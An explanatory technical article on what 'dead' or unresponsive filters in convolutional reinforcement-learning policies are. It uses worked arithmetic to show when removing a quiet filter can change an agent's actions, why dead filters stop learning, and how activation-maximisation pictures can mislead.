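# Dead and unresponsive filters in convolutional reinforcement learning policies: what they do and how to tell

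## What a filter does in a policy network, and what "dead" can mean

Neural networks that choose actions from images use filters, small pattern detectors that scan the whole image. Some of these filters can seem to respond to nothing. When Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues removed one such filter from a network that controls a robot arm, the arm's success rate fell from 81% to 72% (*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, 2019).

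Dai and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise the filter's output. The filter looked dead because the resulting image was almost black. Removing a filter that does nothing should not hurt performance, but "dead" can mean at least half a dozen conditions, and in several of them the filter can still affect what the arm does.

### From an image to an action

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. For the robot arm, the reward was 1 when the tip of the arm came within 10 cm of a target and 0 otherwise.

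The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. A value estimate is a prediction of how much reward is still to come. It can start from the current situation alone, or from the situation plus a particular first action. The second kind has the standard form

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

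The best-known network of this type plays Atari games from the screen. Mnih and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives its dimensions. The input is the last four frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It passes through three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters.

A filter in the first layer is a block of 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, plus one number called the bias. The network lays the block over a patch of the screen, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and adds the bias. It then moves the block four pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. There are 20 positions across and 20 down, so each filter produces a map of 400 numbers showing where on the screen its pattern of light and dark occurs. Each second-layer filter takes all 32 of these maps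 as input, and each third-layer filter takes all 64 maps from the second layer.

What comes out is 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers. These go to a fully connected layer of 512 units, where every unit has its own weight for every one of the 3,136 numbers, and a last layer combines the 512 results into one estimated value per action. The agent takes the action with the largest. (A version from 2013, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes, had two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters.)

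That is a value network, which has no separate policy and acts on its value estimates. A policy network scores the actions directly. Many policy networks also estimate value on a second branch, which helps during training but does not affect the action afterwards. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) uses this arrangement for Atari, with the same three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 64 units, and then a policy branch and a value branch. The robot-arm network is similar but smaller, with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information from one time step to the next, and a final layer that outputs both the policy and the value. Some versions, including the one with the nearly black filter, also received the arm's joint positions, angles and velocities, which enter after the convolutional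 layers.

A filter that feeds only the second branch, the value estimate, can be active on every image, but removing it from the finished policy will not change any action. A similar division can occur among fully connected units. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes a Pong policy with only three active units in its first fully connected layer, and distinguishes units that discriminate between actions from units that encode value.

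Untidy weights are weak evidence that a filter isn't working. Networks that recognise photographs nearly always have crisp edge detectors in their first layer. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found edge-like filters only sometimes in game-playing agents, and never such crisp ones, perhaps because game screens are visually simple.

### How a filter goes quiet

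Between layers, most of these networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. At each position a filter's output is

max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the inputs under the filter, the w's its weights and b its bias. The bias sets how strongly the pattern must be present before anything gets through. With a bias of −1 the weighted inputs have to exceed 1. With a positive bias the filter gives a positive output even on a black screen, where every x is zero.

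Under the strictest definition, a filter is dead if it outputs zero for every input the network can receive. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a dead neuron this way. In the first layer, this can be checked from the filter's weights and bias alone. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest sum a filter can reach is its bias plus all its positive weights. If the positive weights total 1.5 and the bias is −2, the sum never rises above −0.5, so the filter is dead.

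Change the bias to −1 and the same filter could reach 0.5, given a patch with white pixels under the positive weights and black ones under the negative. The game may never show that patch. The filter is then silent: zero on every image that anyone recorded, which does not prove it dead. Much of the literature uses "dead" for this weaker condition. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a neuron is inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays so. ("Silent" has a rival meaning too. *PRIME* (2026), on policies for drones that provide emergency communications, applies it to units according to a score that combines low activity with a weak training signal.)

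The test for silence is stricter for a filter than for a fully connected unit, because a filter outputs many numbers per image rather than one. A first-layer Atari filter outputs 400, and all of them must be zero on every recorded screen.

Other quiet filters are near-inactive, with an average output that is small but not zero. A small average can hide a rare output that matters. A first-layer filter that outputs 2 at a single position in one frame out of a hundred, and zero otherwise, has an average of 2/40,000, or 0.00005, yet that frame might be the one where the ball is about to pass the paddle. Norton counted a fully connected unit as alive if its average output exceeded 0.01 or, under another rule, if its input sum was positive on at least 1 percent of screens. Norton acknowledges that units that fail either rule can still give a small output on a few screens, but calls them dead for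 simplicity. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead call a unit dormant when its average output is low relative to the rest of its layer.

A constant filter, whose output is well above zero but hardly changes with the input, is also uninformative. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with another activation function, tanh, which flattens out near 1 for large inputs. A unit stuck there distinguishes almost nothing, but a test for low activity would not flag it. A constant filter acts as an extra bias for the next layer. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, pointed out that one can add the constant to the next layer's biases and delete the unit without penalty. Evci therefore defined a dead unit as one whose output can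 be replaced by its average with little change in the network's error. By that definition a constant filter is dead however large its output. Setting the output to zero differs from replacing it with its average, because the next layer then loses an offset that its weights had come to fit.

Constant filters are easy to confuse with ReLU units whose input sum is positive on every input, but the output of those units still varies with the image. The ReLU passes their input sum through unchanged, so *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks* (2022) calls them linear. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) calls them "zombie" units. Klein and colleagues use "saturated" for any neuron whose input sum always stays on the same side of zero, and note that no common definition of the term has emerged.

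Judging by its picture, the filter in the robot arm belongs to a further category, blank filters. The picture came from activation maximisation, which searches for an input that maximises a filter's output, and a filter is blank when the search yields no pattern. A blank result does not establish whether the filter is active. For instance, a first-layer filter with negative weights and a positive bias reaches its highest output on a completely black image.

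Finally, a filter may look dead because its weights are close to zero, and the effect depends on whether these are its incoming or outgoing weights. Evci observed that a unit whose incoming weights are all exactly zero always outputs its bias. After a ReLU, such a filter is therefore constant if the bias is positive and dead if it is not. The outgoing weights are those that later layers apply to the filter's map. A first-layer Atari filter has 1,024 of them, 16 in each of the 64 second-layer filters. If they are all zero, the filter has no effect on the action, however active it is.

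| Condition | Observation that establishes it | What the observation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | The largest sum that weights, bias and input range allow is zero or less | Whether the lost filter matters for later training |
| Silent | Output is zero at every position on every image in a stated set | Every image outside the set |
| Near-inactive | Average output over a stated set is below a stated threshold | Whether output is weak throughout or strong on a few images, and how heavily later layers weight it |
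| Constant | Output stays well above zero and barely varies over a stated set | Whether later layers need the offset, and whether other images would move it |
| Blank | Activation maximisation gives a picture without a pattern | Whether the filter is active, and whether the search simply failed |
| Near-zero incoming weights | Direct reading of the filter's own weights | The bias, and whether large inputs make up for small weights |
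| Near-zero outgoing weights | Direct reading of the next layer's weights | Nothing about present effect if they are exactly zero; if they are only small, whether high activity makes up for it |

### What it means for a filter to matter

Whether a quiet filter has a function depends on what counts as a function. In the narrowest sense, a filter has a function if removing it from the trained policy changes the agent's behavior in its usual conditions. The robot-arm result is a claim about function in this sense.

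A filter might instead matter only when the inputs change. Dai and colleagues tested their policies with a distracting yellow sphere in the scene, a dimmed main light, a reflective table and a camera moved by 20 cm. Unlike a dead filter, one that is only silent on ordinary images could switch on in any of these conditions, which might help or hurt the policy. It isn't always obvious which images are ordinary. Some of the arm policies had learned under domain randomisation, in which the simulator kept changing colours and textures at random. Policies for the Jaco arm that trained this way without joint readings did almost perfectly on randomised scenes, but averaged only 65% on the simulator's plain default visuals. The plain scene was unusual for these policies, so filter activity recorded there would be a poor guide to activity under their training conditions.

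The remaining sense of "dead" concerns whether the filter can still learn. Training changes each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the network's error. If a ReLU filter stays at zero, small changes to its weights don't alter the error, so the weights get no training signal. The filter can recover if the preceding units change until its inputs push it above zero again, as *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks* notes. A first-layer filter has no preceding units, so it can recover only if the images change. Revival does happen in some networks, and *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports training methods that reduce or reverse the build-up of dormant ReLU units. Low output does not by itself mean that learning has stopped, because a dormant unit may still receive a substantial training signal, as *PRIME* points out.

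A strictly dead filter therefore has no function in the first two senses, but it may matter a great deal in this one, because it is capacity the network cannot use. Most research on dormant units is about later learning, so its findings do not automatically apply to what a filter is doing now.

### Why a policy differs from an image classifier

To test a filter in an image classifier, a researcher can remove it, rerun the same test photographs and count the errors. A mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a policy's actions help determine its later inputs.

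At every step, the Jaco arm's policy, for example, picks one of five speeds for each of six joints, and in testing it takes the highest-scoring speed. Removing a filter may change the scores without changing which speed scores highest. The arm then moves exactly as before, and the change at that step can affect later steps only if the filter also feeds the policy's memory. If a different speed scores highest, the joint turns differently. Speeds range from −0.6 to 0.6 radians per second and a step lasts 0.15 seconds, so one altered choice can displace a joint by up to 0.18 radians, or about ten degrees. This changes the next camera image and the position from which the arm makes its later moves. The arm may recover, since the target is usually still in view, or it may drift into postures that training rarely covered. Only a closed-loop test, in which the altered policy acts and receives the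 resulting images, can distinguish these outcomes.

The same loop affects any record of activity. Sokar and colleagues stress that an agent's training data come from its own current policy, so each update to the policy also changes later data. The differences between sets of images can be large. Norton measured how far the inputs to the first fully connected layer lie from zero relative to their spread, using six Breakout networks with random, untrained filters. The ratio was about 3 on screens from a mix of random and expert play, and between 13 and 18.5 on screens from random play alone. A Breakout filter that stays at zero throughout random play may never have received a screen with most of the bricks gone.

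## What arithmetic settles: when removing a quiet filter can change an action

A filter that is silent on every recorded screen may still respond to others. Its weights and bias can sometimes rule this out, because they limit how large its output can get on any image. Together with the next layer's weights, they also determine exactly what setting that output to zero removes from the network's computation.

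### Testing for a dead filter

If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, a first-layer filter's sum is largest when the pixels under its positive weights are white (1) and those under its negative weights are black (0). This maximum equals the bias plus the sum of the positive weights, and the filter is dead exactly when the maximum is zero or less.

An invented filter A has a 2 × 2 block of weights, −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a bias of −0.4. Its positive weights total 0.3, so with inputs between 0 and 1 its sum never rises above −0.1, and the filter is dead for any image the camera or game produces.

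A filter whose weights are all negative can still be active if its bias is positive. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), a paper on reviving dead units, describes a unit with positive inputs and all-negative weights as always outputting zero, but this isn't always true when the bias is positive. Filter B has four weights of −0.1 and a bias of 0.3, so it outputs 0.3 on a black patch and reaches zero only when its four pixels add up to 3 or more.

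An untrained filter is unlikely to meet the test by chance. If its bias starts at zero, as in Dai and colleagues' network, it is dead at the outset only if it has no positive weights. For an Atari filter with 256 weights, each as likely to be positive as negative, the probability of that is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A first-layer filter that meets the test after training therefore almost certainly died during training.

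In deeper layers, a filter's inputs are the outputs of earlier filters instead of pixels. One can still calculate an upper bound for each input, multiply the bounds that have positive weights by those weights, and add the results to the bias. If the sum is zero or less, the filter is dead. But a sum above zero no longer proves that the filter can switch on, because the earlier outputs may not all be able to reach their upper bounds at once.

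For example, let one first-layer filter output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are two pixels. Each output can reach 1, so a second-layer unit that adds the two, with a bias of −1.5, has a ceiling of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the test doesn't prove it dead. But x₁ can't be both larger and smaller than x₂, so at least one of the outputs is always zero. Their total never exceeds 1, so the unit's sum never exceeds 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the unit is dead.

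An exact answer must account for which combinations of outputs can occur. One method is to search separately for the input that gives each unit its largest sum, but Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, note that this takes too long for large networks. They also point out that proving a unit dead is much harder than disproving it, because a single input that switches the unit on disproves it, while a proof has to cover every valid input. Their procedure first runs the training images through the network and records which units were never on or never off. It then looks for an input that puts as many of those units as possible into the state not yet observed, and repeats the search until no such input exists. Any unit that has still never been on is then proved dead.

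Serra and colleagues applied this to fully connected image classifiers with up to five layers of 100 units or two layers of 800, and reported run times of minutes. A second-layer Atari filter poses a problem of similar size. At one position, it depends on 512 first-layer outputs, and through them on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in four frames. Since the filter applies the same weights everywhere, a proof for one position covers the whole map. Their experiments did not test whether the search would finish as quickly for a convolutional policy.

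### What the next layer loses

Each unit in the next layer forms its own weighted sum of the outputs it receives. If someone sets a filter's output to zero (other replacement values are possible), the input sum of a next-layer unit changes by

−(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ),

where the h's are the filter's former outputs at the positions that the next-layer unit covers, and the v's are the outgoing weights at those positions. For a first-layer Atari filter, m is 16. The formula is exact, and it shows that the size of the output alone can't determine the effect of removal.

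The last two invented filters are C and D. Filter C has weights of 0.02, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 and a bias of 0.5. Filter D has an average output of 0.01, and its own weights don't matter here. The last column of the table assumes a single outgoing weight v.

| Filter | Output | Change in the next layer's sum on removal |
|---|---|---|
| A (dead) | Always 0 | None |
| B (prefers black) | 0.3 on a black patch, 0 on a white one | −0.3v on black, none on white |
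| C (constant) | Between 0.47 and 0.53 | Between −0.47v and −0.53v |
| D (near-inactive) | 0.01 on average | −0.01v on average, which is −0.2 if v is 20 |

Removing a dead filter changes nothing on any image, and removing a silent filter changes nothing on the images where it is silent. If a policy always takes the highest-scoring action, removing a filter that is silent throughout a run can't change that run. The filter outputs zero on the first image, so removing it leaves the first action unchanged. The next image is then the same too, and so on to the end of the run.

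Dai and colleagues tested their arms on a fixed grid of targets, with the policy always taking its highest-scoring action. If zeroing the nearly black filter caused success to fall from 81% to 72%, the filter must have produced nonzero output at some point in the original test. Otherwise, the drop came from another difference between the two tests, such as the arm's starting position.

### Constant filters, padding and normalisation

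Removing filter C lowers the next layer's sum by roughly 0.5v, where v is the filter's outgoing weight. If v is 2, the drop is between 0.94 and 1.06. Adding 1 to the next layer's bias at the same time leaves an error of at most 0.06.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) proved in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* that this correction, which Evci also described, is exact for a unit whose output never varies, as long as other units remain in the layer. They tested their method on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units each. When training included a mild penalty on large weights, they could remove an average of 18.6 units from the first layer and 11.1 from the second without changing any output, including some always-on units that they merged into others. Without the penalty, they could remove none.

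In convolutional networks, padding can make the correction inexact. Many networks surround each map with a border of zeros so that filters can be centred on the edge pixels. Suppose filter C outputs exactly 0.5 everywhere, and a 3 × 3 filter in the next layer applies a weight of 0.1 to each of the nine positions it covers. In the middle of the image, C adds 9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. Along an edge, three of the nine positions fall on the border, so C adds only 0.3. In a corner it adds 0.2, so no single bias can replace C's contribution across the whole image.

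Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, ran into this problem when they trained image networks to make some filters constant and then deleted those filters. Their correction preserved the network's output exactly only where the convolutions used no padding, so they trained the smaller network a little further to repair the remaining error. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues has no padding, which is clear from how its maps shrink from layer to layer, so a bias could fully absorb a constant filter's contribution.

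Batch normalisation subtracts an average from a filter's sums, divides by their spread, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The average and spread are fixed after training. Ye and colleagues showed that if the next layer has batch normalisation, a constant filter's contribution can go into that layer's stored average instead of its bias.

The effect of zeroing a filter also depends on where in this sequence the zero is applied. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022), a paper on choosing which filters to prune, notes that a zero going into batch normalisation need not come out as zero. In an extreme case, zeroing can make a dead filter active. Suppose a filter's sums before normalisation always lie between −0.6 and −0.1, with a stored average of −0.3, a spread of 0.1, a scale of 1 and a shift of −2.5. The highest value that reaches the ReLU is (−0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so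 the filter is dead. Zeroing the sum before normalisation changes this value to (0 + 0.3)/0.1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the filter outputs 0.5 at every position on every image. Zeroing the output after the ReLU would change nothing, because it is already zero.

Layer normalisation links the units in a layer, because it rescales each unit's sum by a quantity computed from all the sums. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple version that divides each sum by the square root of the total of the squared sums. For three units with sums of 3, 4 and −12, the divisor is 13, so the outputs after the ReLU are about 0.23, 0.31 and 0. Deleting the third unit before the normalisation step reduces the divisor to 5 and raises the other two outputs to 0.6 and 0.8, even though the third unit's own output was 0.

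So removing a dead filter is guaranteed to change nothing only when it is removed after the ReLU. This distinction probably doesn't matter for the robot arm, since the layers that Dai and colleagues list include no normalisation.

### From a changed sum to a changed action

Removing a filter can change the next layer without changing the action. If removal lowers a next-layer unit's sum from −1 to −1.2, its ReLU outputs zero both times. If removal lowers every action score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The chosen action changes only if removal leaves another action with a higher score.

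Suppose a small policy averages filter D's map and adds 20 times the result to the score of one action. D's average is 0.01, so it adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If that action's score is 0.15 above the next highest, removing D puts it 0.05 below, and the policy picks the other action. If D had added 0.2 to both scores, removing it would not have changed which one was higher.

The effect is milder when the policy samples actions according to their probabilities, as the robot arm did in training. With only two actions, a lead of 0.15 gives a probability of about 54% under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities. Removing D lowers this to about 49%.

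If D outputs exactly 0.01 on every image, the next layer's bias could supply the 0.2 instead. But D would have the same average if it output 1 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest. It would add 20 to the score on that one image and nothing on the others, which no fixed bias could reproduce.

Sokar and colleagues say that units with low activity could in theory affect what the network computes, but they expect them to matter less than highly active ones. In most of their experiments, they treated a unit as dormant if its average output was at most a tenth of its layer's average. If the average in D's layer is 1, D falls well below that threshold. Expecting quiet units to matter less is reasonable if outgoing weights are of similar size across the layer, but the threshold does not depend on those weights.

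An outgoing weight of 20 is probably unrealistic in the robot arm, which learned with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Norton notes that one Adam step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, which was 0.00025 for the arm. A weight that started near zero would therefore need about 80,000 steps, all in the same direction, to reach 20. Dai and colleagues trained for at most 5,000 rounds of four updates, which is at most 80,000 steps even if each update consisted of four separate steps.

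A filter can have the same effect without such a weight because its map contains many numbers. If a filter outputs 0.01 at each of 400 positions, and a unit in a fully connected next layer applies a weight of 0.05 to each, the total is again 0.2. Checking a near-inactive filter therefore requires calculating the whole sum of products on images where the choice of action is close.

### Why a dead filter stops learning

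The same arithmetic explains why training leaves a dead filter alone. For one image and one position, write s for the filter's input sum, h = max(0, s) for its output and L for the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient for the weight wᵢ on input xᵢ, which is the rate at which L changes with that weight, is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂h) × (1 if s > 0, otherwise 0) × xᵢ.

The formula for the bias is the same without xᵢ. (The slope of the ReLU is undefined at exactly s = 0, and by convention it counts as zero.) The gradient for an outgoing weight is the next layer's error signal times h. When s is negative, all these gradients are zero, so neither the filter's own weights nor its outgoing weights receive a signal through its output. This is true of filter A on every patch of every image, but not of filter B. On a completely black patch, every xᵢ is zero, so filter B's incoming weights receive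 no signal, but its bias and outgoing weights still can.

A filter's gradient is summed over all positions and all images in a training batch, so a single position where the filter is on can be enough to change its weights. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple network with two kinds of training input, that a unit that is off for one kind can become active on it again if it is on for the other, but a unit that is off for both stays dead forever.

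The problem has been known since the early years of ReLU networks. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a warning from the paper that proposed the leaky ReLU that training would not adjust a unit that never activates. The leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of a negative sum through so that the gradient never vanishes completely.

Douglas and Yu (2018) studied dying ReLU units in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*. In two kinds of convolutional image classifier, they found that units in layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry signals past a layer) were generally on for less than half of the inputs by the end of training, and that this share tended to fall from the first layer to the last. In a simplified model of a single ReLU unit, they also found that a dying unit can learn more slowly however its weights were initialised. Their "dying" units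 have near-zero outputs, so many would count as near-inactive here, but they still learn from the inputs that switch them on.

### How a dead filter can revive

Changes in earlier layers can revive an inactive filter in a deeper layer, but this seems to be rare. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* tracked the filters of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and found that very few of those that became inactive early in training recovered later.

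The paper also compared kinds of random noise in small fully connected networks. Ordinary training noise comes from the gradients, so it affects only the weights of live units. When the experimenters replaced the gradients with random noise that moved all weights alike, far fewer dead units accumulated, presumably because the noise reactivated some of them.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, acts on a filter even when its gradient is zero. It would revive filter A only if it shrank the bias faster than the positive weights. If decay shrinks A's weights and bias by the same proportion, A's largest sum stays negative. If decay is not applied to the bias, as in many set-ups, the positive weights shrink while the bias stays at −0.4, so the largest sum becomes more negative.

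Weight decay can revive some silent filters. On a set of entirely white images, filter B's sum is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it is silent on them. If its weights halve and its bias stays the same, the sum becomes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the filter switches on. But in the ResNet-18 experiments in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, stronger penalties on weight size produced more dead units overall.

Pruning has a similar limit. *Synaptic Stripping* proposes reviving dead units by removing negative incoming weights. This can help a unit whose inputs are always well above zero, but it would not help filter A. The largest sum filter A can reach already assumes black pixels under both negative weights, so removing those weights would not raise it.

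Layer normalisation can also help a dead unit recover if it comes before the ReLU. It makes each unit's output depend on all the sums in the layer, so a dead unit's sum still affects its neighbours' outputs, and Lyle and colleagues proved that a small gradient reaches the dead unit through them. This gradient is much smaller than a live unit's, but Adam and similar algorithms adjust for gradient size, so the steps may still be large enough to revive the unit. If normalisation comes after the ReLU, the dead unit's gradient is zero as usual.

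Finally, the inputs themselves can change. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a toy network that computes max(0, γ tanh(θx)). With γ and θ both equal to 1, an input of −1 gives zero and neither parameter changes. An input of 1 gives about 0.76, and both can learn again. (A unit counts as dead in this example if it is off at one training step, a far weaker condition than the one filter A meets.)

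Even filter A is dead only for pixels between 0 and 1. Subtracting an average brightness of 0.9 from every pixel shifts the input range to −0.9 to 0.1, so dark pixels under negative weights now raise the sum. The largest possible sum becomes −0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.35, so the filter can switch on.

Norton tried a similar change on Pong policies whose convolutional filters were random and never trained. Subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units in the first fully connected layer from 3–6 to 59–63, out of 64. Because the subtraction was in place from the start of training, it may have kept units from dying rather than revived dead ones. Norton's explanation is that most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the layer's inputs form a tight group far from zero. The boundary between a unit's on and off regions then usually does not pass through the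 group, so the unit is either on for every screen or off for every screen.

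## Evidence from pictures of what a filter prefers

A filter's weights and bias can prove it dead, but Dai and colleagues called a filter dead when its picture looked empty. To judge what an almost black picture means, it helps to know which agent it came from and how activation maximisation produced it.

### The robot arms and their pictures

The study, which Dai and colleagues published in *Neurocomputing* in 2022, simulated two robot arms. The Fetch arm reaches for a target on a table by moving its gripper up to 5 cm at a time in each of three directions. The Jaco arm reaches for a target that can be anywhere in a cube with 40 cm sides. Both receive a colour camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. The Jaco task is harder, especially without joint readings, because the agent then has to find its own arm in the image as well as the target.

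Dai and colleagues trained each of the two arms with and without domain randomisation, and with and without joint readings, for a total of eight conditions. Domain randomisation changed the appearance of everything except the target. They trained five networks per condition, each from different random starting weights, for a total of 40. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probabilities of the policy's actions. Each round of training used data from 32 copies of the simulation, each run for 128 steps.

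The pictures come from the best network in each condition. Most first-layer pictures looked like edge detectors, and second-layer pictures had larger shapes. Networks trained without domain randomisation had simpler and more colourful pictures. In networks trained with it, the first-layer edges had higher contrast, and many second-layer pictures resembled the red target surrounded by blue-green.

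The exception was the Jaco network trained with both domain randomisation and joint readings. Several of its first-layer filters looked dead, and the pictures of some second-layer filters showed no particular pattern. The almost black picture is of the second filter in its first layer.

This agent may have needed its camera less than the others did. When the experimenters made the arm invisible, Jaco agents in this condition still reached 92% of targets on average, while no other condition averaged more than 3%. The agent still needed the camera to find the target, but it could evidently locate its arm from the joint readings alone, so it may have made little use of some filters.

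The blank pictures in the second layer may not be independent evidence. A second-layer search can change the image only through first-layer filters that are on. If several of those are off during the search, the second-layer filter may get a poor picture even if it works well on camera images.

### How the search makes a picture

The procedure starts from an image whose 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours) are random values between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps 20 times:

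1. Rescale and shift the image by random amounts, then blur it.
2. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer, and average the chosen filter's output over its whole map.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which that average changes with each of the image's numbers.
4. Divide the gradient by its length and move the image 0.1 in that direction.
5. Reset any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1.

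If x is the image and g the gradient, step 4 is

x ← x + 0.1 × g/‖g‖,

where the length ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of g's elements. Dividing by the length makes every step equally long, however weakly the filter responds.

The random rescaling and shifting favour patterns that raise the output even when their size or position changes slightly, and the blur removes fine speckle. Dai and colleagues warn that even with these measures, the search is unlikely to produce anything like a training image.

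Filter B from the previous section, with four weights of −0.1 and a bias of 0.3, shows how the search can end with a black image. Suppose the whole image is just the four pixels under the filter, all at 0.5 after blurring, so the output is 0.1. The gradient has four elements of −0.1 and a length of 0.2, so one update darkens each pixel by 0.05. After ten updates the pixels are black and the output has reached its maximum of 0.3. The remaining updates change nothing, because step 5 of the search keeps the pixels at 0.

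A black picture is therefore correct for filter B. Such a filter could plausibly develop in the robot arm. At the arm's learning rate, it would take about 1,200 full-sized steps to move a bias from zero to 0.3, and training was long enough for far more.

### Black pictures from filters that respond to patterns

Step 2 averages the output over the whole map, which can hide a pattern. Filter A has weights of −0.5 and −0.3 above 0.2 and 0.1. If its bias is changed from −0.4 to 1, it is always on, but it still distinguishes edges well. Its output is 1.3 where a dark area lies above a light one, 1 on plain black and 0.2 where a light area lies above a dark one.

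If the filter moves one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border passes under all four weights. These add up to −0.5, so brightening any such pixel lowers the average output. The search therefore darkens nearly everything except the bottom row of the image, which turns bright because it passes only under the two positive weights. The picture is almost black even though the filter is a working edge detector.

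This doesn't happen to every edge detector. If the ReLU switches the filter off at some positions, those positions drop out of the gradient, and a pattern can emerge from the rest. Also, when a filter moves several pixels at a time, some pixels are multiplied by only some of its weights. Most of the robot arms' first-layer pictures showed edges, so averaging evidently didn't erase patterns in general, but it might have erased the pattern of an always-on filter.

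On a full image, the steps are also small compared with the distance from random noise to black. That distance is about 64, and 20 steps of length 0.1 can move the image by at most 2. A step that darkens all 12,288 numbers equally changes each by 0.1/√12,288, or about 0.0009, so 20 such steps would take a mid-grey image from 0.5 to about 0.48.

The gradient steps as printed therefore can't explain an almost black picture. The code may have measured the gradient's length differently and taken larger steps, one of the random transformations may have darkened the image, or the contrast may have been stretched for display. If the contrast was stretched, most of the original image might have been only slightly darker than its brightest part. These are inferences from the published procedure, which doesn't show which of them happened.

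### What the search does with a dead filter

If a filter outputs zero at every position, small changes to the image leave the output at zero. The gradient and its length are then both zero, so step 4 divides zero by zero. The procedure as printed therefore has no defined result for a dead filter.

The final picture depends on the code. Programmers often add a tiny number to the length to avoid dividing by zero. The step then does nothing, and the final picture is the starting noise after 20 rounds of blurring, which would probably look grey. Without that safeguard, every number in the image becomes undefined, and some software displays undefined values as black. Such a picture would be completely black, but Dai and colleagues call theirs "almost black", which is a weak reason to doubt that it arose this way.

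The picture also depends on whether the code reads the filter's output before or after the ReLU. The printed procedure cuts the network off at the chosen layer but doesn't specify which output it uses. If the code reads the output before the ReLU, a dead filter has an ordinary gradient, because its input sum still changes with the image. The bias shifts that sum but doesn't affect the gradient, so filter A would get the same picture with its original bias of −0.4, which makes it dead, as with a bias of 1, which makes it always on.

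The search can also fail to produce a picture for a live filter if the filter is off at the start. With a bias of −0.1, filter A outputs up to 0.2 where dark lies above light, but on plain mid-grey its sum is −0.25 − 0.1 = −0.35, so it outputs zero. If the first blur leaves an image close to plain grey, the filter is off everywhere and the search has no gradient to follow. Starting again from a different image, such as a real camera frame, might work.

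If removing the filter caused the robot arm's drop in success, the filter is not dead, but the picture still has several possible explanations. Checking the filter's weights and bias would narrow them down.

Other methods can produce black images for a different reason. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes searches for images that strongly activate filters in two value networks, DQN (the network of Mnih and colleagues) and its later refinement, Rainbow. Some searches penalized the sum of the pixel values, which pushes pixels that don't affect the filter towards zero. A black area may therefore be one that doesn't affect the filter. For a dead filter, only the penalty would act on the image, and it would turn the whole image black.

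### Judging a filter by its weights

One can examine the weights directly instead of searching. Dai and colleagues measured the L1 norm and power spectral entropy of their convolutional filters' weights. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which measures their overall size. Power spectral entropy measures how spatially organised they are.

To calculate the entropy, one first applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the block of weights as a mixture of wave patterns with different widths and directions. If pₖ is the share of the total power (the squared strengths of the waves) that belongs to wave k, the entropy is

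H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Random weights spread their power fairly evenly, so their entropy is close to its maximum, log n. A filter made of regular stripes concentrates its power in a few waves, so its entropy is low.

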